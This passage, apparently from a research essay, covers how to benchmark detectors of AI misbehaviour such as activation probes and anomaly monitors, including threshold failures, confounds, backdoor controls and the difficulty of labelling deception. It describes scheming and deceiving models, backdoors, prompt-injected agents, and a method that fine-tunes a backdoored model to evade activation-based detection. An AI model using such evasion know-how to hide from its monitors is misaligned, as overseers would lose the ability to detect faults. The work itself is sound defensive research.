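Running ten attempts per case is a stress test for systems that may retry a task, but most agents in use might run each task only once. When Gao recalculated the results with only the first attempt, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. At the 10% setting, its detection rate ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which of the ten attempts was used. These numbers are too unstable to predict how the monitor would do in ordinary use.

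The audit has one author, and the two tests planned in advance both fell short of their minimum sample sizes. AgentDojo had 38 bad cases instead of the required 40, and the browser test had 28 normal templates instead of 29. Both tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. For the other two tasks, Gao had already seen results on the same data. All the monitors were probes trained with labels, so the audit can't show how an anomaly detector would perform at these settings.

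### Thresholds on real traffic

Thresholds other than the AgentDojo ones have also failed. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions. MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts that real users sent to a chatbot, depending on the model. The small sample doesn't explain this, because setting MTK's threshold on the same number of real prompts produced fewer false alarms.

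Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, the average share of attacks it caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of its apparent success had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

The false-alarm rate can also be lower in use than it was when the threshold was set. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of deliberately difficult harmless sessions. The monitor flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. They could have lowered the threshold for that traffic and probably caught more misuse.

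## How should such a detector be benchmarked?

Researchers can avoid many of the problems described so far by deciding on the test before they see any results. The following procedure assumes that they have labelled examples of misbehaviour, which are often the hardest thing to obtain.

1. State the target: which behaviour the detector should catch, and at what moment. No single detector suits every target. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), choosing the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight raised the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe.
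2. Use separate examples for fitting, for choosing layers and settings, for setting the threshold and for the final test, and keep all versions of a request together. Choosing on the test set inflates scores, by about 4 to 5 points on average for the graph anomaly detectors in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026).
3. Score only normal examples that the builder did not use for fitting. Fitted examples look more typical than new ones, which can produce a perfect score by itself.
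4. Run baselines in rising order: prompt length, word counts, text embeddings, Mahalanobis distance on one layer, the same distance on layer-wise differences, and a supervised probe. The first baseline that matches the new detector shows how simple a method the test allows.
5. Add harmless but unusual inputs to the normal examples, and report their share. Without them, a detector of unfamiliar text can pass for a detector of misbehaviour. The share matters because it changed the proportion of alarms that were correct threefold in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026).
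6. Show each trigger to a control model that never learned the bad behaviour. If the detector responds just as strongly there, it is reacting to the trigger's text.
7. Hold out whole sources of data. In tests by Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the test prompts came from collections it had not seen.
8. Compare the detectors on the same test examples, and report each difference with an interval. Pairing removes much of the luck of drawing easy or hard examples.
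9. Report how much misbehaviour the detector catches at a fixed low false-positive rate. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% rate.

The baselines in step 4 have different uses. A word-count classifier learns from labelled misbehaviour, which an anomaly detector never sees. This is fair for exposing a confound, because a high score shows that the text alone distinguishes the two groups. Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings, fitted to the same trusted set, is a better baseline for testing whether activations help when there are no labels. The supervised probe shows how much signal is available in the activations. In Fomin's tests on unseen sources, Mahalanobis distance was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than a supervised probe.

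For step 6, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026) trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches a model's weights for the trigger. It ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but just as high in their controls. The method had therefore found text that fine-tuning taught the model to recognize, which need not indicate a backdoor.

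A researcher comparing conditions on one model should also use the same fitted detector for all of them. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on the same Llama model. Refitting the probe for each prompt gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while using a single fixed probe gave AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company's coding assistant has a hidden fault. It switches off a security check when a contractor asks about the test server or an employee asks about the live server, and behaves normally for the other two combinations. A researcher wants a new detector to predict the fault from the prompt, before the assistant replies.

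In the first test, the normal prompts come from the company's logs, and a testing team wrote the bad ones from a template. The new detector, Mahalanobis distance and word counts all score 1.00. Since word counts don't use activations, the perfect scores don't show that activations help. All three methods may be detecting the template.

The researcher then takes 100 requests from a log that was not used for fitting and writes each one in four versions, one for each combination of person and server. This gives 200 normal and 200 bad prompts. Every word occurs equally often in both groups, so a word-count baseline scores exactly 0.50.

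| Method | First test, AUROC | Matched test, AUROC | Matched test, caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 1.00 | 0.71 | 19% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.69 | 17% |
| Word counts | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5% |

The new detector leads Mahalanobis distance by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.07. If the prompts were independent, each of the two AUROCs would have a standard error of about 0.026. The standard error of their difference is then about

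0.026 × √(2(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation between the two detectors' sampling errors. With r = 0.52, this is 0.0255, which gives the interval above. Testing each detector on different prompts would make r zero and widen the interval to between −0.05 and 0.09.

The four versions of a request aren't independent, so the researcher should compute the interval by resampling whole requests, with the same resamples for every detector. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reports that in an early version of its analysis, the detectors got different resamples because they drew on a shared stream of random numbers. Whether a small gap counted as significant then depended on how many detectors were compared.

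There is one more explanation to rule out. The trusted set contains contractors asking about the live server and employees asking about the test server, so the other combinations might look unusual to a detector even in a model without the fault. The researcher therefore trains a control model on the same prompts with safe answers, and fits both detectors to it in the same way. Suppose they score about 0.50 there. The scores of 0.69 and 0.71 then depend on the fault, and the researcher can make two statements:

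- On this test, activations add to word counts. The gap between 0.50 and 0.69 is far too large to be chance.
- The new detector has not been shown to add to Mahalanobis distance.

The first statement covers only word counts. A text embedding might represent the combination of person and server, so the researcher would have to test that baseline before making a claim about text in general. The second statement doesn't mean that the detectors are equally good, because the interval includes leads of up to 0.07. The researcher would need about 2,500 prompts of each kind to have an 80% chance of establishing a true lead of 0.02. Two detectors with similar scores may also catch different cases, so the researcher should check whether combining them beats Mahalanobis distance alone.

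Neither result supports using the detector as an alarm. Gao separates three claims that need increasingly strong evidence: that activations contain a readable signal, that they improve on a particular rival, and that an alarm built on them works at a fixed threshold. The example supports the second claim, with word counts as the rival. The third looks unlikely, because both detectors miss more than 80% of the bad prompts at a 5% false-positive rate. If they also flagged half of a set of harmless requests written in Japanese or pirate slang, an alarm built on either would be worse than useless for a varied group of users.

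### Who decides what counts as misbehaviour?

The researcher in the invented example knows exactly which prompts cause the fault. Someone who plants a backdoor knows which prompts contain the trigger, but still has to check that the model responds to it, since some of the quirky models never learned their faulty rule. When nobody planted the behaviour, the correct label may depend on the model's beliefs and aims.

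In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception. Deception is strategic when a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

Part of the difficulty is distinguishing strategic deception, which is chosen because of what the target will believe, from reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden could be doing either, but if it carries on when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining works. A backdoored model may likewise be producing a trained response to a cue. The two kinds of deception may have little in common internally, so a detector that works on one could fail on the other.

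Role-play makes labels ambiguous too. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure and added novelistic descriptions of its posture and steady voice. This is dishonest by the benchmark's rules, but the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

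A prompt can also change what a model believes, if it has beliefs at all. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They think the prompt really changed its belief about its identity. If so, it would be a mistake to label its answers as lies.

They consider several ways around these problems, but all fall short. Labelling known falsehoods instead of deception still requires knowing what the model believes. Fine-tuning a model to hold a particular belief does too, because someone has to check that the belief took hold. Examples from real use often have even more possible explanations than constructed ones. Detectors built on simple cases may generalise to strategic deception, but nobody can test this without examples of such deception.

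Written reasoning is the most promising source of labels, since models sometimes write that they intend to deceive. But if researchers rely on it alone, they will label any unstated deception as honest behavior. They also won't be able to tell whether a detector responds to deception or only to words about it.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a benchmark on such labels. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. In its reasoning, one model identifies the user as female, and it uses feminine forms when translating into French, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

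Detectors based on activations or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had merely been told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, since proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. The low scores for activations may not last, since *Telling FIBS* reports highly effective probes in the same setting a few months later.

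For most benchmarks of misbehaviour, I think it is more practical to label acts than motives. We can check whether an agent carried out an attacker's instruction, or whether its code contains a planted flaw, without settling what the model believed. Smith and colleagues also see value in well-specified targets like these, though they differ from strategic deception. Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish a "weak hope", that a detector of something correlated with lying will help auditors, from a "strong hope", that it will justify confident claims about a model's beliefs. Labels based on acts are enough for the weak hope.

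### Proposed test designs

Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, proposes several benchmarks in which the researcher knows the right answer.

One task is measurement tampering, a practical version of Christiano's vault. The model can make the measurements look good without making the underlying situation good, and the detector has to flag the cases where it does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a benchmark for this. Jenner would like harder tasks, provided there are strong reasons to think they are solvable, because otherwise a failure could mean either that the detector is weak or that the task is impossible.

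Another design, natural mechanism distinction, uses two mechanisms that a model already has from its ordinary training, which avoids the worry that planted behaviour is unusually conspicuous. A third group of designs would imitate bad behaviour that first appears in deployment. Backdoored models have already produced their bad behaviour in training, but a scheming model might never have done so. Jenner suggests that adversarial examples, and cases where a misleading pattern from training stops holding, might be better stand-ins.

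A reader of Jenner's post suggested controlling for the output by searching for a string of odd text that makes a model answer "170" to any sum, then comparing those prompts with sums whose answer really is 170. The replies are identical, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the reply. The odd string is still a confound, and Jenner notes that if the answer happens to be correct, it's hard to know how much the unusual mechanism was involved.

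*The Window Is in the Reasoning* matches the inputs instead. It compares an agent's continuations from the same starting point, some of which obey an injected instruction. Before a continuation begins, the cases are identical, so every text monitor must score exactly 0.5. Any other score would mean the test has a mistake. However, this design can't measure how well a detector warns before the agent starts to respond.

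Jenner also recommends attacking the detectors, for example by fine-tuning a model to evade them. Petrowitsch and colleagues attacked methods that compare a suspect model with the original. When they penalised the model for giving the backdoor's words extra probability on ordinary prompts, comparing activations or outputs no longer revealed the backdoor, but comparing weights still did. Other changes hid the backdoor only from the weight comparisons. A benchmark without such attacks could have made either approach look reliable.

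Jenner worries most that every benchmark with a known answer may be a poor imitation of the real problem, and that this may be hard to detect. Jenner proposes using many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. This guards against methods that exploit one benchmark's quirks, but not against a flaw that all the benchmarks share.

### Objections to matching

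Matching can remove real signal along with the confound. If the attacks that matter are long, a test with equal lengths discards useful signal. Fomin found that signal and confound can be hard to separate inside a model. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified a prompt's source lowered accuracy on new sources by an average of 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The effects on individual collections of attacks were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one and falling by 34.4 on another. A low score after this kind of correction is therefore weak evidence that the original detector was useless. Matching by rewriting prompts, as in the invented example, is safer because it doesn't edit the activations directly.

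Matching can also introduce new confounds. In the role-play test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, false answers always came with a system prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and true ones never did. The researchers made a matched version by putting both kinds of answer after the same prompt. One probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, while another's barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. But the true answers now contradicted the model's assigned role and were also less probable than the false ones. The first probe scored so far below 0.5 that it was probably tracking something that matching had reversed. Researchers should therefore run the simple baselines again on the matched set and treat a baseline score well below 0.5 as a warning, just like one well above it.

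I would report results from two tests. A matched test, which pairs each attack with a closely matched harmless input, shows what the detector responds to. Its AUROC is a poor forecast of how many attacks the detector will catch, because real attacks don't come in such pairs. Forecasting that requires a second test with a realistic mix of traffic, where the detector may use any feature that will still be there in deployment.

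Finally, a detector that ties with a baseline may still be worth running, for example as a first filter that uses little compute. The researcher then tests whether the new detector is almost as good as the baseline, rather than whether it is better. In the invented example, the interval from −0.03 to 0.07 makes it unlikely that the new detector is more than 0.03 worse than Mahalanobis distance. If the researcher had decided in advance that a loss of 0.05 was acceptable, and the new detector used less compute, this would be a good reason to use it. But few new detectors will use less compute than Mahalanobis distance.
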